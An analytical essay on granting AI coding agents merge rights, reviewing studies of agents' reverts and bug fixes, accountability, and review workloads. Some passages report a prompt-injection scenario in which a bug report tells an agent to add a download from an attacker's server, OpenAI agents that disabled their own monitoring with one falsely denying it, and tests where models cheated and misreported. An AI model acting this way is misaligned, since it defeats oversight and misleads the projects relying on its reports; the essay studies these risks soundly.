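These differences don't show which agent is most trustworthy. Nobody assigned the tasks at random, so Codex may have received easier ones. Searching commit messages misses faulty code that someone quietly rewrote, and a "revert" message on a busy file may refer to someone else's change. Such misattributed reverts may be why Kraishan's revert rate for people is so high. Khosravani and Mockus, who counted reverts differently, report rates of 0.9% to 1.6% for people.

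The comparison with people is also harder to interpret because the pull requests came partly from different projects. The human ones came from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. At least 12,000 of Codex's must therefore have come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. If those projects tend to fix faulty code instead of reverting it, or write less informative commit messages, Codex's revert rate would be lower even if its code were no better.

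A team that wants to use these rates to grant merge rights faces two further problems. The rates cover only merged changes, and fewer than half of Copilot's pull requests were merged. The rest might have done much worse. The people in the sample were also contributors in general, whereas Apache chose its committers from the contributors it trusted most, so an agent that matches the average contributor hasn't yet met a committer's standard.

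The newest pull requests date from July 2025, well before the models in use at the end of 2026. Kraishan cautions that the results may not apply to later versions.

### Newer evidence on merged code

Agents look worse when researchers count bug fixes instead of reverts. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that later pull requests specifically repaired 3.7% of agents' merges within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of such a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents. Codex had the highest rate of the five agents, at 5.5%, while Devin's was 3.7%. Codex therefore compares well with Devin on reverts but badly on fixes. Perhaps its bugs are easier to fix than to revert, or its users assign it different work.

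More recently, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories until May 2026. Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same overall rate as people's. But within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The estimate for reverts was also higher for agents, but too uncertain to establish a difference.

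Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more upkeep relative to people's in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. For each additional ten percentage points, the relative upkeep was about 6% higher. This is consistent with review catching agents' mistakes, but projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that such results can easily change with the method of analysis. The study tracked 854,139 lines and analysed them in 88 ways. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human-written code. Only three showed this when the analysis accounted for lines in the same repository having related histories. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines.

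Rahman and colleagues also reran other researchers' methods on their own data. The differences Kraishan found in follow-up commits disappeared when Rahman and colleagues compared agents and people within the same repositories, though they didn't test the revert rates. Using Xia and Miller's method, they found fewer bug fixes for agents than for people under one way of classifying commits and more under another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

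The evidence on reverts is mixed. Khosravani and Mockus found that Claude Code had a lower revert rate than people (1.1% against 1.6%), and so did Aider, an open-source agent (0.17% against 0.90%). OpenHands, another open-source agent, had a higher rate than people (1.38% against 1.03%).

Agents' merged code may need more bug fixes than people's, perhaps 50% more, but these studies don't suggest that it is drastically worse. Their results support letting agents contribute, but depend too much on the choice of method to justify giving a particular product merge rights. A project would learn more by auditing an agent's work on its own codebase. A merge also isn't proof of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that they often introduced new code quality problems, some of them severe.

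### The same fault in every copy

Suppose each committer has a 5% chance of misunderstanding how a project checks users' permissions. Among 20 people who learned the subject separately, on average one will have the misconception, and the other 19 could notice the mistake. With 20 copies of one agent, there is a 95% chance that none has it and a 5% chance that all do. The average number of mistaken committers is the same in both cases. But if the copies are wrong, none is likely to correct the others, and other projects using the same agent may have the same problem.

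Using models from several companies should help, but their errors can overlap too. Rahman and colleagues asked three models from different developers to classify the purpose of 618 commits. All three agreed on 521, but their answer differed from the human label for 14% of those. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, and classifying commits isn't the same as writing code. Still, three models that agree shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

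If projects label commits with the model version, a project that finds a fault shared by every copy of the model can at least warn everyone who uses that version. It can't do the same for a misconception shared by an unknown number of people.

### Unusual tasks and hostile input

An agent's past work predicts its future work only if the two are similar. An agent that has made 10,000 clean updates to software dependencies has shown that it can do that task, but this record is of little use in predicting how it would change the login system. A team that trusts an agent more will naturally give it harder tasks, which may differ from the work that earned the trust.

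A clean record is weaker evidence that an agent can be trusted when attackers look for cases the record doesn't cover. Agents read bug reports, web pages and other people's code, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of these. For example, a bug report might tell the agent to add a download from the attacker's server as part of the fix. Ordinary tasks may never include such an attempt, so a clean record doesn't show that the agent would resist one. Attackers can fool human committers too, but if an agent is publicly available, they can first practise on a private copy, which they can't do with a person, and then use whatever works against other projects.

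Agents may also misjudge what they are allowed to do. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. We can't tell from two cases how common this is, but commit-then-review depends on committers recognising which changes to discuss first, and these agents failed to do so even when the need for discussion was obvious.

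Fixed rules can replace some of this judgment, though they cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. A team can block an agent from certain directories, or require approval whenever the agent has struggled with a task. *Who Finishes the Job?* offers some support for the second rule. Within the same repository, an agent's merge that took ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

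### Passing tests and good faith

Good faith, in the sense that matters to a project, means that an agent won't take a forbidden shortcut when one is available and will accurately report what it did. We can ask whether an agent meets this standard without knowing whether it has intentions.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give reasons for concern. The models had to find hidden text in a computer system while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from 475 runs per model, including cheating rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked about their behaviour afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a project still can't rely on an agent's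 own account of its work.

The security startup Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These were hacking tests, so the rates may not apply to ordinary programming.

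Gemini 3.8 Flash is also good at programming. With Copilot CLI, it solved 82.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 5. A project that chose agents by how many tasks they solved would have rated it highly. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on how developers trained a model, "and not just raw capability". A new version could therefore be both better at programming and more prone to cheating.

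Even a low rate of cheating matters when an agent does a lot of work. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks that offer a tempting shortcut, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 such tasks is about 55%. Nobody knows how many ordinary programming tasks offer such a shortcut.

Trust in a human committer can fail in the same way. XZ Utils is a compression program that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, this person released versions with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of some computers through their remote login service. Part of the malicious code was disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the released packages but not in the public repository, so someone reading only the commits would have missed the script. Andres Freund, a software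 engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were slightly slow.

Jia Tan built the kind of record on the XZ project that earns people commit rights, apparently for that purpose. So a good record doesn't prove good faith in a person either. But the deception took years and compromised one project, whereas a hidden fault in a popular model could affect thousands of projects. On the other hand, a team can put an agent through hundreds of secret tests before handing over control, which the XZ project couldn't have done with Jia Tan.

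### What record would be enough

No study has established how good an agent's record must be before the agent can safely merge its own changes, but the evidence suggests what a reasonable rule would look like.

Merge rights should belong to a specific combination of model version, product version, instructions and permissions, and cover one type of task in one codebase. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which an agent earns more autonomy for a class of tasks by meeting set targets and automatically loses it if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. At the highest level, the agent could merge and deploy changes within limits that people set.

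Barrak and colleagues show why the type of task matters. They tentatively suggest delegating modifications to existing infrastructure settings, but only in pull requests that don't disclose the agent, where its involvement shows up only in the commits. Within the same repositories, projects merged these modifications about as often as people's. When the pull request did disclose the agent, projects merged modifications 9.3 percentage points less often than people's. Barrak and colleagues recommend targeted review when agents add resources to existing infrastructure, because 24.1% of such changes broadened permissions. So did 10.4% of the modifications, so a project that delegated these would still need an automatic check to send any change that broadens permissions to a person. The researchers chose their criteria after seeing the results, and a high merge rate doesn't prove that changes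 are safe, so their categories are only a starting point.

For a low-risk type of task, a team could require 300 varied changes that people had closely reviewed without finding a serious defect. It should then wait at least 30 days, and preferably 90 if a hidden fault could do serious harm. Only closely reviewed changes should count, because a merged pull request that nobody read provides little evidence.

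The team should also run a few hundred trials that tempt the agent to cheat or contain hostile instructions. Requiring a perfect result in 300 trials would be very strict, since an agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would fail the test about nine times out of ten. If Gray Swan's scenarios are a fair guide, few if any current agents would reliably pass. A team could accept one or two failures from an agent that can edit only documentation, where a shortcut would do little harm. It shouldn't accept any from an agent that can change authentication, release scripts or its own monitoring. Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out an attack nobody had thought to test. For now, people should approve changes in those areas before they are merged.

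Merge rights should end when the model changes, even if the new version scores better on benchmarks. The team can repeat the old tasks and trials within a day or two, but it still needs new audited changes and time to see how they turn out. If a company replaces its model every six months and the team waits 90 days for those results, the agent will have merge rights for less than half the time each version is in use. A change to the agent's instructions could require only repeating the tasks and trials, unless it also gives the agent new permissions or a new type of work.

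## Who answers for a change an agent made

Even an agent with an excellent record will sometimes merge a bad change. At Apache, a colleague who noticed one could write to the committer named in the log. Committers took more care because they expected blame for mistakes, they were available to explain and repair the code, and they learned from what went wrong. The same person did all of this, so the projects had no reason to ask which part mattered most. With an agent, each part may fall to a different person or to nobody.

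### Why blame makes people careful

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated a potential offender as someone who weighs possible gains against possible losses. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a 50% chance of a $100 fine costs as much on average as a 5% chance of a $1,000 fine. Becker also noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity.

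Nobody chooses to write a bug, but a committer does choose how hard to look for one. A committer who cared only about blame would make an extra check if

*a × t × F > k*

where *a* is how much the check lowers the chance of a defect, *t* is the chance that colleagues find the defect and trace it to its author, *F* is the penalty, and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose half an hour of checking costs $40 and lowers the chance of a serious defect from 4% to 2%. If colleagues trace every defect, the penalty has to be worth more than $2,000 to the committer. If they trace half, it has to be worth more than $4,000. The formula leaves out pride and concern for users, which probably motivate many committers more than blame does.

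Apache developers who committed a defect faced mild penalties: a public correction, some loss of standing, and perhaps an evening of repairs. But when reviewers noticed a defect, they usually replied within hours, and the commit carried its author's name. By Becker's reasoning, a small but likely penalty can deter as well as a severe but unlikely one.

A project can't fine an agent, and the agent loses no income or friends if its reputation suffers. Any penalty therefore has to fall on the operator.

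### What an operator can be careful about

A penalty can only influence what a person controls. An operator who reads every line of an agent's change can take the same care as a committer. If the operator hasn't read the change, they can't make it safer, but they can affect all of the agent's changes by choosing its tasks, permissions, model and tests.

Writing automatic checks may be a better use of the operator's time than reading changes. Suppose an agent merges 250 changes a week and 2% of them contain a serious defect. If the operator can read two changes in an hour and catches half of the defects, an hour of reading prevents an average of 0.02 defects. If the operator instead spent that hour writing a check that lowered the defect rate to 1.5%, the check would prevent an average of 1.25 defects in the first week alone. Such a check may be hard to find, but even a far less effective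 one could prevent more defects than reading.

Blaming operators for a missing test or an overly broad permission could make them more careful. It would be less useful to blame them for overlooking one bad line among thousands. They might respond by running fewer agents, or they might accept occasional blame so they can keep working fast.

A project may need to run fewer agents. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who must pay for any harm they cause have a reason to limit a risky activity as well as to do it carefully. People who must pay only when they were careless have no reason to limit it once they meet the standard of care. Similarly, a project gives operators a reason to limit their agents' output if it holds them responsible for every bad change, whether or not they read it, but not if it only checks that they reviewed the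 change.

### When nobody can pay for the damage

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared holding people liable after they cause harm with setting safety rules beforehand. Liability works better when the people taking the risk know more about it than the rule-maker does. It is also cheaper to run, because it costs nothing until something goes wrong. Rules work better when the responsible party couldn't pay for the full harm or would often escape liability. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both.

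The inability to pay matters most for agents. A 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage would justify spending up to $10,000 on prevention, but someone with only $50,000 to lose has an expected loss of $500 and no financial reason to spend more than that. A developer who loses a job over an outage loses far less than a large retailer does in six hours without a working checkout. The employer can pay more, so it makes sense for customers to hold the company responsible and for the company to set rules for its developers.

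Open-source licences usually disclaim liability for defects, and contributors mostly risk their reputation, which a newcomer has little of. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a new contributor who sent a large set of machine-generated patches to the memory management documentation. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no answer. Corbet remarks that someone who had written so many pages by hand would once have cared enough to defend them. The newcomer could abandon the patches and lose almost nothing.

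An operator may also escape blame for a defect in an agent's change because it surfaces long after the merge, when the operator has moved to another team. The case for holding operators liable is strongest where they know best what could go wrong, as with a small internal tool that their own team uses. A faulty change to authentication or billing could do more harm than any operator could make good, so Shavell's argument favours rules set beforehand, such as approval or restricted permissions.

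### Rules that require a human signature

Several projects have decided that a person must take responsibility for AI-assisted code. The Linux kernel's rule grew out of a 2025 meeting of its maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to put the consensus in writing but did not commit to enforcing it.

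A kernel contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding this line. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug must never send the fix itself. The kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand their entire submission and be ready to respond to review comments.

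The signature makes it more likely that colleagues can trace a defect to a person, which raises *t* in the inequality above. It doesn't show that the person read the code, so the rule works only if contributors are honest about what they understand.

The Linux kernel project also used to ask contributors to disclose AI use with an "Assisted-by: LLM" tag, as a September 2026 copy of its documentation shows. In October, Levin proposed dropping the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 recent commits carried it, though developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the tag, and others deliberately left it out. Linux creator Linus Torvalds argued in the same discussion that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. By November,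 the documentation no longer included the request for the tag.

Dropping the tag doesn't change who is responsible, but a reviewer who sees no sign of AI has less reason to ask whether the contributor understands the patch. The tag didn't name a model, so it wouldn't have helped a project keep a separate record for each one.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Generative Tooling Guidance*, first issued in 2023, dealt mainly with copyright. It made contributors responsible for checking that a tool's terms and output were compatible with open-source licensing, and recommended naming the tool in the commit message. An older rule from the Apache web server project goes further by making committers responsible for the quality of third-party code they bring in.

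At Anthropic, an internal version of an agent called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code, while engineers direct the work and own "final approval". Clinton says human accountability is central even when Claude both reviews and merges the code. The company logs AI approvals, agents' tool calls and agents' messages to each other so it can work out afterwards which agent did what, but Clinton doesn't say which person answers for what the agent did.

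### Passing the work to reviewers

An operator who skips the checking saves time, but somebody else may have to do it instead. An October 2026 study, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Most had reviewed more than 20 AI-authored pull requests, and 78% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones became common. The study coined the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer inherits when a change looks complete but nobody has explained it, tested it properly or agreed to maintain it.

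Many respondents look for a responsible person before they start reading. About 42% wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 32% checked for an explicit statement of ownership. About two thirds required passing tests, but these weren't enough on their own, especially for refactors, which are meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. With tests passing, 52% would probably accept a person's refactor without further explanation, compared with 20% for an AI's.

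The survey may overstate that gap. Reviewers always answered the question about AI code second, and its wording mentioned additional *human* explanation, which could have prompted them to want some. They also reported only what they would do, and may be less strict when they are busy.

Among the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 43% described strain or frustration at having to do work that the submitter had skipped. While a change is waiting for approval, reviewers can refuse to start until somebody explains it. They lose this leverage after a merge because the code is already in the project. If they refuse to read it then, the skipped work falls to whoever has to deal with the code next.

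### Making one agent responsible

An operator may run a team of agents, each responsible for part of a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety by giving the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case was fatal, and each treatment cost $4,000. The agents had one target for catching cases and another for limiting costs. No program could meet both, so they had to choose how much weight to give each.

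Teams gave less weight to safety than the single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Coders kept to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. The average gap across models was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the analysis controlled for whether any agent had done these things.

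Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, raising the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. The average gain was 32 points when the project manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team. Without that specification, having a safety lead was less dependable with two of the models.

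This suggests that an agent can take more care without the threat of a penalty. The safety lead faced no greater penalty than the other coders, but it had a clearly defined job and the permissions to do it. An operator could copy this fairly easily. But an agent that can edit every file can also do more damage, so appointing a safety lead conflicts with confining agents to a few directories.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The language model that labelled the agents' transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to label bad runs as neglectful, though it had to quote evidence. All the agents were Claude models. Srinivasan and colleagues studied programs built from scratch, so their results do not show whether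 a safety lead would help agents that maintain a large existing codebase.

### Repairing a change after the session ends

The Subversion developer who answered a reviewer with "Oops" still remembered what the code was for. An agent keeps this kind of knowledge in its session, which includes the task, the files it has read, and what it has written. A new session has none of this unless somebody supplies it.

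*Code Review Was Built for a Slower World* (Mitchem and Rallojay, 2026) describes closing 30 AI review comments at once. Most of the comments were valid, but the session that wrote the code had ended, and a new agent would have had only the diff and the comments to work from. Mitchem and Rallojay recommend running reviews inside the coding session, though they have a tool to sell. The Linux kernel documentation gives similar advice for bug fixes, on the grounds that an AI assistant generally writes a better fix in the session where it found the bug. Neither source provides measurements. Reviewing during the session also can't help with faults that people find after the merge, which commit-then-review relies on someone to repair.

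How much the lost session matters depends on the fault. A new agent can add a missing check for an empty list without knowing the code's history. Code that looks wrong but is deliberate is harder. Say an agent limited a program to three attempts at placing an order because the operator had mentioned that the supplier blocks customers after a fourth. A new agent investigating failed orders might raise the limit to ten and get the company blocked.

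A saved log of the session would contain the operator's remark about the supplier. It might not contain the real reason for every decision, since a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influenced its code. The log of a long session may also be hard to search, and a sentence in the commit message explaining the limit would be much easier to find.

A committer can usually explain a change made that morning, but two years later may have forgotten the reasons or left the project, while a log stays the same. Compared with the committer, a new agent with a log is therefore probably at its greatest disadvantage in the first few hours after a change, which is when Apache's reviewers usually replied. An operator could deal with this by keeping the session that made the change available until reviewers have finished.

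Somebody also has to start the repair. A comment on merged code has no effect unless the operator reads it or has arranged for it to trigger a new agent session. Corbet doubts that people who submit generated code they don't understand will be able to maintain it, or will care enough to stay and try. An agent could do some of that maintenance, but only while somebody keeps running and paying for it.

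### Learning from a mistake

A committer who learns from a reviewer that a variable holds garbage after an error will probably watch for the same problem in other programs. A review comment on an agent's change doesn't alter the underlying model, so the next session may repeat the mistake.

Anthropic tries to prevent this by writing the lesson down. Its agents follow secure coding guidelines stored in instruction files called CLAUDE.md and in shared "skills". Clinton explains that when an agent discovers a new class of bug, Anthropic updates the relevant file to stop such bugs recurring. One respondent to the survey on review costs does the same after any comment that led to a meaningful change. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI has a similar practice.

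Writing a lesson into a file that agents read works better in some ways than teaching people. If 20 committers share a misconception, somebody has to correct each of them, whereas one edit to the file can reach every agent that reads it. The lesson remains when an employee leaves, and colleagues can check whether it is right. It can also still apply after a change of model.

But the agent's instruction file contains only what somebody thought to put in it. Suppose an agent forgets to check that a user is allowed to download an invoice. A person who made this mistake might realise that they had misunderstood the whole permission system, and ask for help before changing it again. With an agent, whoever updates the instructions has to draw that conclusion. An instruction to check permissions before downloading invoices may not prevent the same mistake with contracts, while an instruction to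 always ask before changing anything that involves permissions could delay a lot of harmless work.

Written instructions also have to be kept up to date, and agents have to read them. Clinton says Anthropic's controls would weaken if skills went stale or if newly discovered classes of bug were never added to CLAUDE.md. Corbet noticed that contributors often don't read the kernel's documentation, and that their language models apparently don't either. Where an automatic check can block a mistake, it is more reliable than an instruction to avoid it.

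People may be learning less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that 28% of the substantive answers about communication described reviews of AI-authored code as more direct and transactional, with less mentoring. If an agent fixes its own bug and then updates its own instructions, the operator may never find out what went wrong, and so get no better at judging which tasks to give it next.

### What an operator can take over

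Of the three jobs, repair is the easiest for an operator to take over, because an agent can fix code that the operator has never read. A team could test this with merged changes that later proved faulty. It would give each change to a new agent with the original session's log, a new agent without the log, and a developer who knows the codebase, then compare how many faults each fixed without breaking anything else. The test should include several faults with an obvious but wrong fix, since the log ought to help with those.

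However carefully an operator sets up an agent, they can't take a committer's care over a change that nobody has read. A project could test whether operators understand the changes they sign off on by questioning them soon after a merge, without letting them look at the code again. It might ask what the change does if a payment fails halfway through, and put the same question to colleagues who had seen only the change's title. If the operators answer no better than their colleagues, signing off hasn't made them understand the change.

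A company could test whether blame improves the setup by auditing merged changes and randomly dividing its operators into two groups. It would name operators in the first group in any findings about their agents' changes, and send findings about the second group's changes to the whole team. If blame works as Becker's theory predicts, later audits should find fewer defects per change in the first group. The company should also check how those operators achieved any reduction, since adding tests is more useful to it than giving agents only trivial work.

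Learning is harder to hand over to an agent, because an operator can give it a specific lesson but must still judge how widely that lesson applies. To test whether the agent generalizes from a new instruction, a team could rerun old tasks many times with and without it, including tasks where the same misunderstanding would cause a different bug. If the agent stops forgetting the permission check on invoices but still forgets it on contracts, it has learned little beyond following the instruction.

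## Whether changes are small and few enough to be read

An operator can't read agents' changes as carefully as a committer would if there are too many lines. Apache's committers usually had time because changes were small and few. Size and number matter together because a team needs enough readers for the total number of lines. Fifty changes of 20 lines and two of 500 both come to 1,000 lines, though people may read the smaller changes better.

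### Why small changes are easier to check

A reviewer has to work out how each changed line affects the others. Reviewing Apache's fix for invalid request lengths meant keeping only one number and one check in mind. In a 500-line change, the server might read the number near the top and use it near the bottom, with a dozen other decisions in between.

Small changes also make a fault easier to trace after the merge. If a test passed last month and fails now, a developer can run it on the version halfway between and keep halving the range until one commit is left. This takes about ten runs for a thousand commits. The developer then has to search that commit for the fault, which takes longer if it has 500 lines than if it has 20. Undoing a small commit is also less likely to remove useful work along with the fault.

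Much of the advice on the size of changes comes from a study of code review at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review tools. *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI* reports that reviewers in the study found the most defects per line in changes of under 200 lines, and fewer per line in larger ones. Larger changes may contain fewer defects per line, perhaps because they include more repetitive code, so reviewer fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

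Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the defects themselves. For *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers and graduate students reviewed about 100 changed lines in a small Java game. The lines combined a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code, and contained three planted faults. Half the reviewers received everything in one pull request, and half received the feature and the reorganisation separately. The second group raised fewer false alarms, but the researchers don't claim that it found more faults. With 14 people in each group and only three faults, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Both groups also read the same code, so the experiment tested the effect of splitting a change rather than its total size. On size, the paper cites a 2019 study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, who found that reviewers performed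 significantly better on small changes.

### From lines to hours

A day's work at Apache is roughly nine commits of 20 lines each, or 180 lines in total. In Kraishan's 2025 data, the median pull request changed 63 lines for Codex and 495 for Claude Code. At Honeycomb's rate of about 70 changes a day, pull requests of those sizes would total 4,410 lines for Codex and 34,650 for Claude Code, or about 25 and 190 times Apache's total.

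SmartBear advises reviewing no more than 500 lines an hour. The table uses that rate and assumes each reader can spend two hours a day on review.

| Changes a day | Lines in each | Lines a day | Hours of reading | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 (typical of Apache) | 180 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 70 | 63 (Codex median) | 4,410 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 70 | 235 (mean for Copilot's agent on .NET) | 16,450 | 32.9 | 17 |
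| 70 | 495 (Claude Code median) | 34,650 | 69.3 | 35 |

The figures in the rows based on medians are probably too low. Multiplying the median by the number of changes understates the total when a few very large changes pull the mean far above the median. For example, five changes of 10, 20, 63, 200 and 2,000 lines have a median of 63, which gives an estimate of 315 lines when the actual total is 2,293.

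The third row uses a mean to avoid this. Microsoft reports that its developers merged 535 pull requests from Copilot's coding agent into the core of its .NET programming platform over ten months. These pull requests added more than 95,000 lines and removed 31,000, a mean of about 235 changed lines each.

The same calculation helps explain why Lopopolo's team at OpenAI stopped requiring people to read changes before merging. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines daily, which takes nearly five hours at SmartBear's maximum speed.

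Line counts can also overstate the work of reviewing. If an agent renames a function in 300 files, a reviewer can check the rule the agent followed, search for the old name, and skim the rest. A team should count such changes separately, or it will conclude that it needs people to read code that a program can check.

### The ratio of changes to readers

Seventy changes a day needn't be too many. FreeBSD averaged about 88 commits a day for 12 years. At 20 lines each, a day's commits would total 1,760 lines and take three and a half hours to read, and the project had enough committers to share the reading. Commit-then-review required a manageable ratio of changes to readers, so a large project could handle far more changes than a small one.

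On a project run by people, the ratio of changes to readers stays roughly steady because a new committer brings more changes and another reader. Osmani (2026) adds in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Review therefore kept pace without anyone designing it to.

Neither fact holds for agents. An operator who starts a third agent adds a writer but no reader, and the agent writes faster than anyone can read. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The chief technology officer of &above, an AI firm, told LeadDev that the number of open pull requests on a project there went from three or four to more than 20.

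Under the table's assumptions, one person can read 1,000 lines a day, which is about 16 changes of the median Codex size but only two of the median Claude Code size. An operator could keep up with several agents that make small fixes but fall behind a single agent that builds large features.

### How queues grow

Waits become long even before agents produce more than people can read. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reader, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait before a review starts is

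*t × u / (1 − u)*

where *t* is the average time a review takes and *u* is the share of the reader's available time that reviews take up. Suppose reviews take half an hour. If they fill 80% of the reader's time, a change waits two hours on average. If they fill 95%, it waits nine and a half. About 19% more changes have made the wait nearly five times as long. Once reviews would need more than all of the reader's time, the queue grows every day.

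Assembled seems to have reached that last stage. The median wait for a first review there rose to over 16 hours. Wang reports that the company was creating many more pull requests but merging only slightly more, and that most open ones weren't getting merged.

A company can miss the added review work at first. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a software team whose first quarterly report after adopting AI looks encouraging, with more code and more completed tickets. Six months later, review queues are longer and senior engineers spend more of their time correcting code that had looked functional.

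If Assembled had merged changes before reviewing them, the review queue would have been just as long. A faulty change would have been in the shared code for those 16 hours before anyone read it, whereas a first reply at Apache usually took two to four hours.

### Longer reviews at hundreds of firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on review queues. The two Harvard economists used data from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineers' work. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the economists could compare how firms changed just after adopting them with how firms that hadn't yet adopted them changed over the same months. The comparison works if both groups would have followed similar paths without the agents.

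The paper's November 2026 revision uses more recent data. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the new figures. The review figures from the August version come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article.

| After a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
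| Sample | 718 firms, to March 2026 | 655 firms with 720,542 engineers, to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work (resolved issues) | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (from submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Both versions show much more code but little more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang find a similar pattern on GitHub, where three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

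The August version also shows that the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%. If a firm opened 100 pull requests a month before agents and 123 with them, reviewers would go from requesting changes on 13 to requesting them on about 31. At the old rate they would request changes on only 16 of the 123, so most of the increase comes from the higher rate, not the higher volume.

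The August version found no significant change in pull request size, so that higher rate can't be due to reviewers having more lines to object to. Long queues can't explain it either, because waiting doesn't add faults to a change. This suggests that the drafts got worse, or at least that each one needed more correction before a reviewer would accept it.

The November figures offer some support. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour firms put into review rose by 43.4%, slightly more than the number of pull requests did. Approval still took 56.1% longer, which suggests that the extra review per change was not enough to prevent delays.

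Reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer told the economists that their company had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. On that project, a single senior colleague could approve changes and looked at the engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this would lengthen reviews even if the code were no worse.

The rise in comments is weaker evidence of poor drafts, because AI reviewers may account for most of it. By March 2026, AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments at the firms in the study. If the count of comments per pull request includes theirs, then of the 135 comments for every earlier 100, AI wrote about 31 and people wrote about 104, roughly as many as before. Formal requests for changes are harder to explain this way, though some AI reviewers can make those too.

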